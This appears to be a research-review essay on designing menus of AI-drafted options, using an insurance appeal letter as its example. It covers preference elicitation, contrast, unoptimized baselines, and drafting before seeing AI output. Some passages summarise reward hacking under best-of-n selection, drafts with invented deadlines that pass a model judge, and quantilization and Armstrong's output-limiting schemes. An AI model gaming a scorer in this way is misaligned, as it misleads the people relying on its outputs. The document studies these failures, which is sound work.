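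Variety helps people choose by taste much more than by quality. For example, a firm letter with an invented deadline is a real alternative to a conciliatory one, but a model judge that never sees the policy will probably pass it despite the false deadline. More varied sampling doesn't make the selector better at telling good options from bad ones (their sensitivity, or d'), and it may give them more kinds of claim to check. The options also have to differ in ways the selector cares about, which random sampling can't ensure.

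These studies did not run experiments in which people chose from the menus, so they did not measure how much of a menu's variety reaches the choice. Zhang and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in their outlines reached the outputs. With data from such experiments, the same formula would show how much of the variety reaches the choice, using the menu in place of the outline and the person's pick in place of the output.

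## The case for deliberately contrasting options

A menu of four options has room for only a few differences, and random variation may leave out the one that matters. Suppose the person with the refused insurance claim knows which argument to make, but not whether the letter should be warm or brief. Four randomly varied drafts may differ in argument, greeting and layout but all be about equally warm and equally long. Supporters of deliberate contrast want the system to identify which of the selector's preferences are still uncertain, then show options that differ on those. Varied sampling can still supply the candidates, but the system would choose which ones to show for their differences rather than at random.

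Li and Zhu (2024) argue in *Balancing Optimality and Diversity* that this selection can't rely on generic measures of variety. Such a measure can give a high score to two plans that are interchangeable to the person deciding, and a low score to two that differ in the one respect that determines their choice.

### One comparison tests one direction

The idea comes from preference elicitation, the study of how to learn what people want by asking them questions. Market researchers, for example, describe a product by its scores on several attributes and assume that its appeal is a weighted sum of those scores. The weights are the customer's preferences, which the researchers don't know. If only two attributes of a letter matter, its appeal is

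u = w₁ · warmth + w₂ · brevity

A selector who prefers draft A to draft B shows that w₁ times the difference in warmth (A minus B) plus w₂ times the difference in brevity is positive, where w₁ and w₂ are the weights the selector gives to warmth and brevity. The comparison therefore tests the weights only in the direction in which the two drafts differ.

Each answer rules out some weights. The polyhedral method, which Wei, Liu and Xu (2026) build on in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*, tracks the weights that fit all the answers so far and looks for a pair that will cut this set roughly in half. It avoids pairs in which one option is better on every attribute (a criterion called nondominance) and prefers pairs in which the person could easily choose either option (choice balance). The cut should also shorten the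 set along its longest dimension, where the uncertainty is greatest.

A company that shows many users one menu each can also learn something this way. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, proved that one comparison per person is enough to find the option with the highest average appeal, given enough people and a free choice of pairs. Two comparisons per person are needed to show how widely preferences vary, and in principle they reveal the whole distribution of preferences.

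### Why near-ties can be the best questions

The polyhedral method assumes that people never answer by mistake. Methods that allow for mistakes usually choose the pair with the highest *expected information gain*, which is the mutual information between the weights W and the pick Y. Mutual information is symmetric, so the system can calculate it from its uncertainty about the pick:

I(W; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | W)

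H(Y) is the uncertainty in the system's prediction of the pick. H(Y | W) is the average uncertainty that would remain if the weights were known. With a good pair, the system therefore can't confidently predict the pick, even though the selector would be fairly sure of it whatever their weights.

The best question is often one where the system predicts a tie, even though a pick between options that appeal equally to the selector reveals almost nothing. The prediction is an average over all the preferences the system treats as possible. The drafts should tie on that average but differ widely in appeal to each possible selector, which happens when each draft is stronger on a different valued attribute.

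For example, suppose draft A scores 5 for warmth and 1 for brevity, and draft B scores 1 and 5. The system considers the selector equally likely to be a warmth-lover, with weights of 0.75 on warmth and 0.25 on brevity, or a brevity-lover, with the reverse. To the warmth-lover, A is worth 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 1 = 4 and B is worth 2. These values are reversed for the brevity-lover. Each draft has an average value of 3, so the system predicts a tie, but either selector values their preferred draft 2 points more than the other and, by the logit rule, chooses it 88% of the time.

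If the selector picks A, Bayes' rule gives

P(warmth-lover | A) = (0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 0.88

Picking the warm option again, from a new pair with the same trade-off, would raise this to about 98%, while picking the brief one would return it to 50%. The table compares this pair with two others.

| Pair (warmth, brevity) | Warmth-lover picks the first | Brevity-lover picks the first | Expected information |
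|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1) and (1, 5) | 88% | 12% | 0.47 bits |
| (3, 3) and (3, 3) | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| (5, 5) and (3, 3) | 88% | 88% | 0 bits |

The last pair produces a clear winner and still shows nothing about taste, because both kinds of selector prefer the same draft.

Equal predicted appeal is only a rule of thumb, though, and calculating the information gain is safer than aiming for it. If the system is already 80% sure that the user prefers warmth, the first pair yields 0.32 bits. Improving draft B until the predicted appeals are equal would lower that to 0.23 bits, because a user who prefers warmth would then see a much smaller gap between the drafts.

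*Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) derives the best pair of options to show when the system's uncertainty about the selector's ideal follows a bell curve. The two options sit on opposite sides of the system's best estimate, along the direction of greatest uncertainty. Under a common model of noisy answers, moving them further apart always helps. But Nadagouda and colleagues argue that people lose any common ground for comparison when options are too different, so their model makes answers less reliable at long distances and favors a moderate gap. They assume this drop in reliability and don't measure it in people.

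They also point out that if a system works out the ideal pair and then finds the nearest existing draft to each half separately, the two drafts may differ in an entirely different direction from the ideal pair. The system needs to choose the drafts as a pair or have the generator write them to specification.

A review in *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (2026) found that only two of the methods it covered chose questions based on uncertainty about the person's preferences. The rest used random questions, a diverse sample of options, or questions that were always about the current favorite. Always asking about the favorite risks settling too early on an option that is only better than similar ones.

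### Finding the best option with fewer questions

Often the system needs only the best option, not a full account of the person's preferences. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (Calvo Pascual and Mazurek, 2026) presents a method for this called ALEC. It starts with a few comparisons that link all the alternatives, then uses the answers to rank them. Next, it asks the person to compare the top-ranked alternative with the highest-ranked one it hasn't yet been compared with. ALEC updates the ranking after each answer, so the top-ranked alternative can change. Once that alternative has been compared with all the others, ALEC moves on to the second-ranked one.

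With 15 alternatives there are 105 possible pairs. For each number of comparisons, the table shows how often the alternative estimated to be best was actually the best in simulations.

| Noise in the answers | Random pairs, 30 | ALEC, 30 | ALEC, 45 | All 105 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 74.2% | 82.1% | 85.9% | 85.5% |
| Medium | 61.4% | 68.2% | 75.2% | 76.1% |
| High | 43.8% | 56.0% | 65.2% | 67.5% |

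Well-chosen questions made most of the full set unnecessary. However, another method, which chose questions to reduce uncertainty about all 15 alternatives, did no better than random pairs at medium noise, with 60.6% after 30 comparisons. Much of the information it gathered was about alternatives that were never going to win. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) applies the same lesson to medicine, where clinicians have time for only a few comparisons. It measures how much information each question would give about the treatment effect the researchers want to estimate.

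ALEC can also stop early. In one set of simulations, it stopped when it estimated at most a 10% chance that the leader was more than 5% worse than the best alternative, or when it reached a cap on questions. This saved 11–36% of the questions allowed after the starting set. The leader was actually more than 5% worse in at most 9.5% of the runs that stopped before the cap.

These simulations involved no people, and the simulated answers were more informative than a pick because they also gave the strength of each preference. Few people would answer even 30 questions about one appeal letter. Adaptive questioning makes more sense for someone who writes such letters every week and uses a system that remembers earlier picks.

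### Generative curation

Li and Zhu's method, generative curation, is meant for decisions where the system has little chance to ask questions first. They split an option's appeal into two parts,

ℓ(A) = Y(A) + U(A)

where Y is the part the system can score and U covers everything else the selector cares about. The system can't see U, but it makes an assumption about how strongly U for one option correlates with U for another. It then tries to maximize the expected appeal of the best option on the menu. If the options have similar visible scores, this is approximately

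average Y + σ · E[max Z_i]

where σ is the importance of the unseen criteria and each Z_i is a bell-curve variable standing for the selector's unseen reaction to option i.

Replacing near-duplicates helps much more than adding options. Offering a choice among four options gains about 1.03σ if the unseen reactions to them are uncorrelated. If every pair of reactions has a correlation of 0.9, the gain is only 0.33σ, and doubling the menu to eight such options raises it to 0.45σ.

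The best way to spread the options depends on the assumed correlations between reactions to different letters. If similar letters get similar reactions, the menu should favor the extremes, such as a very warm letter and a very brisk one, because the reaction to a letter in between would be easy to predict from the reactions to those two. If a small change in tone can change a reaction sharply, the menu should cover the whole range, with some extra weight near the ends. The goal here is a good pick, while the goal of information gain is to learn the selector's taste, but near-duplicates help with neither.

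Li and Zhu measured *regret*, the gap between the best option on the menu and the best one possible. In a two-dimensional test problem with menus of 20, their method, generative curation, had an average regret of 0.57. A method that only maximized the distance between options had a regret of 1.41, although its menus were slightly more diverse by Li and Zhu's own measure. Optimizing the visible score alone gave 1.70, and random options gave 2.21. This is good evidence that the kind of variety matters, but Li and Zhu drew the simulated preferences from the type of random process that their method assumes.

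Li and Zhu also applied the method to police districts in Atlanta, where planners had to group 78 small areas into six patrol zones with similar workloads. The police had rejected an optimizer's top-rated plan because its boundaries cut off access to some highways. Generative curation produced four plans that roughly halved the original variance in workload, and one closely resembled the plan the city had adopted in 2019. But Li and Zhu again simulated the unseen preferences instead of asking the police to choose among the plans. The method had the lowest regret across a wide range of settings for σ, but not all of them.

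The model also assumes that the selector always recognizes the best option on the menu. That is reasonable when options differ in warmth or highway access, but not when an appeal letter contains an invented deadline.

### Showing the difference

A contrast is useful only if the person choosing notices it. Someone skimming four 300-word letters may not see that one asks for a review and another threatens a complaint to the regulator.

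Technology companies have published advice on this for years. *A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compared guidelines from Apple, Google and Microsoft and included a category for multiple options. Apple's *Multiple options* recommends offering diverse options but not too many, since people have to evaluate each one. It also recommends briefly describing options that look alike and highlighting their differences. Apple's example is a map that offers toll-free, scenic and highway routes.

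For the appeal letters, the labels might be "warm, one page, asks for a review" and "brisk, four sentences, asks for a review". Placing the drafts side by side, with matching parts on the same row, would let the selector compare the two requests without searching for them. Labels could also help a little with quality. If one draft gives a deadline of 30 days and another gives 60, the selector can see from a label showing the disagreement that the deadline needs checking. Labels won't expose a mistake that every draft contains, and a label written by the generator can be wrong.

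Apple also advises listing the most likely option first and, where it makes sense, selecting it by default. This saves time but makes the choice less informative, because someone who accepts the default may not have compared the options.

The selector could also do more than pick one option. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* tested six feedback interfaces with 360 people, who judged text summaries and color-enhanced images. It recommends letting people rank several options and space them out to show how much better one is than the next.

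### Decoys and compromises

How appealing an option seems can depend on what else is on the menu. Suppose the menu has the warm draft (5, 1) and the brief draft (1, 5), and the system adds a third that scores 4 for warmth and 1 for brevity. Nobody should want the new draft, because it is less warm than the warm one and just as long. But it makes the warm draft look better by comparison and can lead some people to choose that draft over the brief one. Consumer researchers call this the decoy effect. In the compromise effect, adding a more extreme option, such as a letter that is even warmer and longer, makes the warm draft more attractive because it is now the middle choice.

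The logit rule allows for neither effect. It assumes that a new option takes picks from the existing ones in proportion to their shares, so the ratio between the warm draft and the brief one stays the same. A system that updates its estimates by this rule would therefore wrongly attribute a decoy's effect to a preference for warmth. A company could also add decoys to steer people toward the option it prefers.

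Supporters of contrast can reply that random menus accidentally contain decoys too, and that careful design can remove them. The nondominance criterion rules out the third draft above, because the warm draft is at least as good on both attributes. The compromise effect is harder to avoid, since any three options along one line have a middle. Designers can show only two options, or vary which option is in the middle and check whether people keep picking the middle one. Varying the middle option takes many picks, so it suits a company with many users better than one person who needs one letter.

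### Who chooses the question

When a menu contrasts a warm appeal with a brief one, the system's designer has decided which question the selector answers. The selector may not have thought of complaining to the regulator instead of appealing, and choosing between the two appeals won't bring up that option. In generative curation, the designer frames the question through the assumed correlations, which determine which options count as different. Clear labels may strengthen the designer's influence by drawing attention to the chosen contrast and away from everything else.

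The usual reply is that every menu frames a question. If a model produces four polite requests for a second look, its training has shaped the choice without the selector being told. A labeled contrast at least lets the selector see the framing and object to it. This is a fair answer to the claim that random menus are neutral, but the chosen contrast may still be the wrong one. A designer could reduce that risk by asking the selector beforehand which differences matter, or by reserving one place for an option that differs in an unplanned way. The first takes the selector's time, and the second uses a quarter of a four-option menu.

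### When a forced pick misleads

The most serious objection is that people may not have fixed weights that each pick reveals. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model people as holding several priorities that can conflict, some of which apply to a whole series of decisions.

In their simplest example, a chooser allocates two goods between two people, one of whom is a relative. The chooser cares mostly about equality and slightly about family. Equality requires one good each, so who should get the first depends on who gets the second. When the chooser is asked about each good separately, equality gives no reason to prefer either person, and the slight preference for family decides both answers. A standard learning method then puts all the weight on family and gives both goods to the relative, which is close to the worst outcome by the chooser's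 own values. Flanigan and Si prove that when a priority balances out in this way on every question, no method can recover its weight from such comparisons alone, however many there are.

A person cannot express a wish for similar cases to be treated similarly through a single pick, however well the system contrasts the drafts. This matters little for someone writing one appeal letter, but more for a claims manager who picks AI-drafted replies all day and wants that consistency across customers.

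Even a single choice can mislead the system when the person is torn, which is likely when two options are equally appealing but involve different trade-offs. Suppose the selector in the earlier example values warmth and brevity equally. They will pick the warm draft half the time, and the system, which allows only for warmth-lovers and brevity-lovers, will assign 88% probability to a preference they don't have. In interviews where 20 people each talked through three choices about who should receive a kidney, Flanigan and Si found signs of indecision in 18.

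They then simulated people who, when torn between options, flipped a coin, followed their most important priority, or chose the option most like themselves. The errors in the learned weights reached 14–24% of the maximum possible. Compared with the best available decisions, the resulting decisions lost at most 2.6% of the value at stake on average, but 17–39% in the worst cases. The average matters most for a tool that drafts letters, but the worst case is hard to accept in a system that allocates kidneys.

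An "I can't decide" button helps a great deal in these simulations, because indecision is evidence that the weights are nearly balanced. With a moderate amount of indecision and 100 questions, the error in the weights was 0.014 when people could report being torn and 0.16 when they had to choose, on a scale that runs to 2. Flanigan and Si assumed for this comparison that indecision didn't distort the forced answers, which gave forced choice an advantage. Real people might press the button to avoid thinking, which would make it less useful.

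The button doesn't solve the problem of values that apply across cases. For those, Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to state their priorities directly, then using those priorities to interpret their picks. They haven't tested this, and people often can't say what they want until they see it, which is a problem menus were supposed to avoid.

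## The case for showing an unoptimized baseline

An "I can't decide" button records that two options are close, but not whether either is good. If all four appeal letters come from a generator tuned for approval, the selector can compare them only with each other. Every letter may state a deadline confidently, and the selector may assume that appeal letters normally do this. Supporters of an unoptimized baseline would add an option that wasn't tuned for approval. If that plain draft mentions no deadline, the selector can see that optimization may have added the confident deadlines and has a reason to check them.

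### Four kinds of baseline

The most informative baseline can be a sample from the model as it was before preference training. With the same prompt, any difference between that sample and the tuned drafts comes from the training, apart from random variation. But a designer who rents another company's model usually can't get such a sample. A base model also continues text instead of following requests, so it needs a different prompt, which might itself cause differences between the drafts. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026), which compares base and tuned models as predictors of human decisions, gives each kind of model its own prompt format and then swaps the formats as a control. A copy of the model saved after supervised fine-tuning but before preference training avoids most of the prompt problem.

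The first unfiltered sample from the tuned model is much easier to get, because the system has already generated it. It shows what the filtering changed, but not the effects of tuning, which all the drafts share.

The status quo, or the person's own earlier version, shows whether the AI's options improve on what the person already has. For the insurance claim, that might be the short note they sent last week. (A commit-first design has the person write a new draft for this purpose.)

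A "None of these" option shows whether the selector finds the best option on the menu good enough, but it contains no text to compare with the others, so it can't show what optimization changed.

### Why choice experiments let people decline

Health researchers have studied this last kind of baseline for years. In a discrete choice experiment, people choose repeatedly between hypothetical treatments or programs, and researchers infer from their choices how much each feature matters. Many of these experiments include an opt-out because patients can decline in real life. According to *The Effect of Including an Opt-Out Option in Discrete Choice Experiments* (Veldwijk, Lambooij and colleagues, 2014), people who would rather decline but are forced to choose tend to pick at random or take the least extreme option. This adds noise and makes the results a poorer guide to real behavior. *Investigating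 Patients' Preferences to Inform Drug Development Decisions*, a study of migraine treatments, included "no treatment" because forced choices can also overstate how much patients value a treatment's features.

A forced pick also hides whether the selector would send any of the drafts. Suppose the selector can choose one of four equally appealing drafts or "none of these." Under the logit rule, "none" gets about 8% of the picks if each draft is one unit more appealing than sending nothing, and about 40% if each is one unit less appealing.

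Veldwijk's group asked 781 Dutch patients with type 2 diabetes to choose between lifestyle programs, nine times with an opt-out and nine times without. With the opt-out, an average of 46% declined, and 21.6% of the patients declined every time. The forced answers did not show this. Both sets of answers gave the programs' features the same relative importance, but they implied different prices for an exercise schedule. *Musculoskeletal patients' preferences for care from physiotherapists or support workers* left out the opt-out partly on the grounds that it changes the estimates little and reduces statistical power. An opt-out is therefore more useful for learning whether people want any of the options than for learning which features they prefer.

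Declining is also ambiguous, because some people do it to avoid a hard trade-off. In the diabetes study, patients with less education declined more often, as did those who saw the opt-out in the first half of the questionnaire. *Methodology to derive preference for health screening programmes using discrete choice experiments*, a review, strongly recommends a dual-response design, in which people first make a forced choice and then say whether they would decline if they could. An AI tool's interface could follow "Which letter is best?" with "Would you send it?", which keeps the comparison and adds one click.

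Chatbot Arena has a similar option, a button for "both are bad". In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analyzed 1.26 million blind votes on pairs of unchanged models from May 2023 to August 2024. Voters rejected both answers 17.1% of the time on average, but for any given pair this share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Individual voters also became harsher over time, but the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend in 2024. "None of these" therefore measures options against a standard that rises as people get used to better AI.

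A fixed baseline can correct for this. Chen and colleagues estimated each month's shift in standards from votes on other unchanged models, which reduced the average drift from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A company that tracks "none of these" should therefore keep showing some old, unchanged options. It should also record "no preference" separately. Lee found that ties on Chatbot Arena were most common between closely matched models, with a median tie rate of 21.1% among pairs that split no wider than 60–40, and that discarding ties makes preferences look easier to detect than they are.

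### Measuring appeal that quality doesn't explain

An unoptimized text baseline lets a company estimate how much of an optimized option's appeal comes from its quality. Suppose people see 100 pairs of insurance letters, one optimized and one plain, unlabeled and in random order. They prefer the optimized letter in 95 pairs, but experts who check the letters against the policies find it better in 60. In at least 35 pairs, then, people preferred an optimized letter that the experts did not find better.

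Experts judged the plain letter better in 40 of 100 pairs, but people chose it in only five. Even if all five choices were right, people chose the worse letter in the other 35 pairs, so the 35-point gap is the smallest possible share of wrong choices. If all five were wrong, the share is 45%, the largest possible.

People can choose badly even when the gap is zero. If people and experts each favor the optimized letter in 60% of pairs, but in different pairs, as many as 80% of people's choices could be wrong, so the company needs to compare the two judgments pair by pair. A large gap can also arise without the letters fooling anyone, because people may have wanted a warmer letter while the experts checked only the facts. The method also needs many pairs. With 200, the margin of error on this gap would be 7 to 8 points, so the method suits a company better than a person with one letter to send.

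It takes little optimization to reach a 95% preference rate. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, show that the sample a scorer ranks best of n outscores a new plain sample n/(n + 1) of the time, because the new sample has one chance in n + 1 of scoring highest of them all. With 19 candidates the rate is 95%, whether the scorer rewards sound arguments or impressive phrasing.

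Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, also measure success by how often the chosen output beats a plain sample, but they judge the winner by true quality. They prove that best-of-N filtering is optimal by this measure if the designer tunes N and the scorer usually agrees with true quality. With too many candidates, though, the filter starts to select outputs that the scorer overrates. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines this as the range where stronger selection keeps raising the score but lowers the true reward. A company could test for this by repeating the blind comparison with 4, 16 and 64 candidates and checking whether the experts' ratings fall as the preference rate rises.

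The experts need something the selector lacked, such as more time or the full policy. The experts should judge both letters in every pair without knowing which is which. The company also can't use their judgments in training or filtering, or the generator may learn to satisfy the experts too.

Wen and colleagues provide a good example of such a check. Groups of three to five people, working without a time limit, had settled the answers to the study's reading questions. Programs had to pass an average of 34 tests, whereas evaluators in a pilot wrote only about 2.4 simple tests per program. The evaluators also didn't know whether an output came from before or after RLHF. Chandna and colleagues criticized the study and also found that the training setup cut off about a third of the programming problems. Their criticisms weaken Wen's result but not this way of measuring it.

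### Armstrong's random pick

Stuart Armstrong's *Chatbots or set answers, not WBEs* (2015) suggests a stricter baseline to limit what a powerful AI could do through its answers. The AI's output should be something that another source could credibly have produced. Armstrong had earlier proposed a whole-brain emulation (WBE), a computer simulation of a person's brain, as that source, but then realized that something much simpler would do.

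Suppose the AI must predict which of 1,000 stocks will rise most in the coming year. The baseline picks a stock at random, so each stock has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being picked. In another version, internet users submit answers and the AI selects the best one. If the AI is off, the system picks one of the submitted answers at random.

Having the AI pick from a fixed list of answers separates choosing an answer from writing one. The AI can't add persuasive wording, and a pick from 1,000 answers conveys at most about 10 bits of information. For the insurance claim, a consumer charity could write 20 appeal letters and have the AI pick one for each customer. If the AI's picks won no more appeals than random picks, its selection would add nothing, no matter how much customers liked the letters. However, none of the 20 letters would fit a particular claim closely.

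Armstrong sketched the idea but reported no test of it. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that most of the setup seemed meant to prevent side effects, which a designer could do more directly. In Christiano's version, the system uses the AI's output normally 96% of the time. In the remaining 4%, it leaves the AI off, runs it and destroys the output, or shows an evaluator either the AI's output or a human's. The system penalizes the AI if an observer could tell whether the AI had run, or if the evaluator could tell its output from the human's.

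### Quantilization

Quantilization uses a baseline to limit how far the system optimizes. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarizes the original work by its researcher Jessica Taylor. A quantilizer ranks the options in a trusted base distribution by score and picks at random from the top fraction q, rather than taking the highest-scoring option. With q = 0.1 and plain samples as the base, it would pick at random from the best-scoring tenth of plain drafts.

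Let D(a) be the probability of draft a under the base distribution, and let c(a) be its hidden cost, which may be unknown but is never negative. The quantilizer drops the drafts outside the top share and scales up the probabilities of the rest:

Q(a) = D(a)/q for drafts in the top share, and 0 for all others

No draft is therefore more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Multiplying by the cost and summing over all drafts gives

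Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q)·c(a) = (1/q) · Σ D(a)·c(a)

so the expected cost is at most 1/q times that of a plain sample. (Ties at the cutoff need a small adjustment that doesn't affect the bound.)

If 1% of plain drafts contain an invented deadline, at most 10% of drafts from a 0.1-quantilizer will, even if the scorer ranks invented deadlines above everything else. Best-of-n filtering has a similar limit, since by the formula in Gui and colleagues, no draft becomes more than n times as likely as before. But this limit loosens as n grows, and with the same scorer, the best of 64 drafts would contain an invented deadline about 47% of the time.

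The bound applies to each draft separately, so on a menu of four independent drafts from the 0.1-quantilizer, the chance of at least one invented deadline could reach 34%. MIRI also warns that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If a harm occurs only when two picks combine, two separate 0.1-quantilizers can make it 100 times as likely.

Lowering q raises the average score, but with diminishing returns. If scores follow a bell curve, the top 10% of drafts average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean and the top 1% about 2.67. Lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore raises the average score by about 0.9 standard deviations but allows ten times as much hidden harm.

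Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, found that the guarantee is most useful when the score may leave out serious harms but not unlimited benefits. If hidden benefits are unlimited too, they could offset equally large harms in the base distribution, and a quantilizer might keep the harms and lose the benefits. In that case, only imitating the base distribution has any guarantee. Carey's informal account, *when to use quantilization*, also explains that the base has to be trustworthy because people may forget to warn against a mistake, so the method depends on them rarely making that mistake themselves.

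Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple games in which the score had a loophole. In one, the score rewarded a simulated hopping robot for leaning forward, and a fully optimized agent leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers beat the full optimizers in all three games, but they clearly beat plain imitation of human players only in the hopping game and did somewhat worse in the other two.

Soft best-of-n, a later variant, picks from the candidates at random but favors those with higher scores. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it with 75 candidates on models that control robots. Without any selection, the robots completed 43.8% of tasks safely. Moderate randomness raised that by about 8 to 9 percentage points, but much more randomness lost most of the gain.

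### Few direct tests

No published experiment seems to have added an untuned draft to a menu of tuned ones and measured whether people then chose better. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) came close by showing 16 people four anonymous responses, including one from an untuned base model, but they were asked which best matched the style, tone and content of a reference text, not which they preferred. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), writers edited an AI-written paragraph until it reflected their opinion, then chose between that paragraph and their own, with ties allowed. This is the closest test of including a person's own version as an option, though there were only two options.

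Social media companies have run much longer comparisons. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports that several platforms gave some users a roughly chronological feed for months or years. Those users spent substantially less time on the platform, and fewer stayed. This gives companies a commercial reason to avoid baselines, but it doesn't show that the optimized feed was better for users. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), researchers asked Twitter users which tweets they valued in each kind of timeline, because time spent may reflect automatic behavior more than considered preferences.

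### What a baseline costs

A weak baseline makes the options beside it look good. If a base model's draft rambles, hardly anyone will pick it, so the preference rate for the tuned drafts will be high however poor they are. The rambling draft may also act as a decoy for the tuned ones. A designer can reduce this problem by using the strongest baseline available, such as the first unfiltered sample or a letter from a consumer charity, and by reporting the experts' verdict alongside the preference rate.

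The baseline also takes up a place on the menu. By the formula from generative curation, the expected gain from choosing falls from about 1.03σ to 0.85σ when a menu has three options with uncorrelated appeal instead of four. Offering "none of these" avoids this loss. A company that only wants to measure the gap could show a text baseline on one menu in twenty, much as Christiano's scheme reserves a few percent of cases for checks. But on the other nineteen menus, the selector would have no plain draft to compare with the tuned ones.

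Labels are harder to get right, because a label such as "untuned draft" would probably affect people's judgment. In *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), when editors with at least a master's degree learned that AI had written an abstract, the share of their edits that restructured the text fell by 16 percentage points and the share that substituted wording rose by 19. Learning that a human had written it had the opposite effect. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), authors who didn't know the source saw AI-written text as closer to ready for submission. Blind pairs avoid the label's influence, but a selector who doesn't know which draft is the baseline can't see what the optimization changed. Chatbot Arena offers a reasonable compromise by revealing the models' names only after the vote.

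An untuned sample may also be useless or unsafe. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) defends the value of base models but argues that only safe systems should be given to the public. A company could screen the baseline for safety without selecting it for approval, much as the platforms kept some quality filters on their chronological feeds. Each filter makes the sample less of a true baseline, so the company would need to disclose its filters.

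## The case for having people draft before they see AI output

A baseline gives the selector something plain to compare with the polished options, but they see it at the same time as those options. Supporters of commit-first designs think that is too late. They argue that someone who has seen a polished option uses it as a starting point, so people should record their own view before seeing any. Suppose the person with the refused insurance claim wanted to complain that nobody came to inspect the kitchen. After reading four fluent letters about policy wording, they may pick the best of the four and forget the inspection.

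In a commit-first sequence, the selector reads the refusal and the policy, then writes a draft or at least notes what the letter should argue. The interface reveals the menu of AI letters only after that, and the selector keeps their draft, switches to one of the AI's letters or combines them. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes a similar sequence for accountants, in which the software would hide the AI's output until the accountant had entered a conclusion, the main evidence for it and a confidence level from 0 to 100%.

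Supporters hope that drafting first will make people harder to sway. They also point out that comparing the draft with the final choice shows how much the AI options swayed them, which would be useful even if drafting didn't make people any harder to sway.

### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first information one receives. *Suicide Risk Assessments* credits the idea to psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman and warns that a risk score can anchor a clinician.

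Suggestions attributed to AI can sway even experienced radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. With a wrong suggestion, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The test was harsh, and the review cautions against applying the figures directly to practice.

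Experience protected readers more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers each examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable 23.3% of the time, down from 63.3% without AI. Very experienced readers did so 63.3% of the time with or without AI.

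These readers may have anchored on the suggestion, or they may have trusted the AI more than themselves. Drafting first should help against anchoring, but someone who defers to the AI can write a good draft and abandon it as soon as they see the AI's options.

Anchoring is harder to see in writing, because people can absorb an AI's ideas without copying its sentences. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, had 47 people write about a short story, with an AI suggestion beside the editor for at least one of two tasks. To allow for ordinary overlap, they compared every response with the same AI text, including responses from people who hadn't seen it. People who saw a complete AI answer wrote text closer to it in wording and sentiment than people who hadn't. But the study gave complete answers only for the analytical task and an outline for the creative one, so it can't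 show whether an outline influences people less.

People who draft first anchor on their own draft rather than on the AI's output. This is an improvement when the choice is a matter of taste, because the designer wants to learn the person's own view. If the choice is about quality, whether drafting first helps depends on whether the person or the AI is more often right.

### Measuring how far the menu moved someone

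Psychologists have a standard procedure for measuring how much people rely on advice, called the judge-advisor system. As *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes it, a person makes an initial judgment, receives advice and then makes a final judgment, and researchers calculate reliance from the two judgments.

For judgments on a scale, a common measure is

influence = (final − draft) / (advice − draft)

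Suppose a reader rates each letter's firmness from 0 to 10 without knowing where it came from. The selector's draft scores 8, the four AI letters average 3, and the letter the selector finally sends scores 4. The influence is (4 − 8) / (3 − 8) = 0.8, so the selector moved 80% of the way from their draft's score to the menu's average. A value of 0 means they kept their original firmness, and 1 means they matched the menu's average.

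Some of that movement might have happened anyway, because people often soften an angry letter on a second reading. A company could check this by giving another group the same extra time but no AI. If that group's average also starts at 8 but falls only to 7, while the average for people who saw the menu falls to 4, the menu accounts for three of the four points.

The result also applies only to people who drafted first. If drafting makes people harder to influence, the record will understate how much the menu influences people who don't draft first. To check this, the company would need to randomly assign some people to see the menu straight away, then compare the letters the two groups send.

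A person's own draft can also reveal preferences that their choice among AI options can't. If all four AI letters are equally conciliatory, choosing one doesn't show whether the person wanted a firm letter, but a draft they wrote beforehand can.

A shift can be harmless, because the selector may have learned something. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents recorded a reading of each mammogram, saw the AI's output and could then revise. When they changed the diagnostic category, they gave a fairly even mix of reasons, including that the AI had pointed out something they had missed and that they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. Asking selectors "What changed your mind?" in the interface could therefore help separate learning from deference,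 although people don't always know why they changed.

### Cognitive forcing

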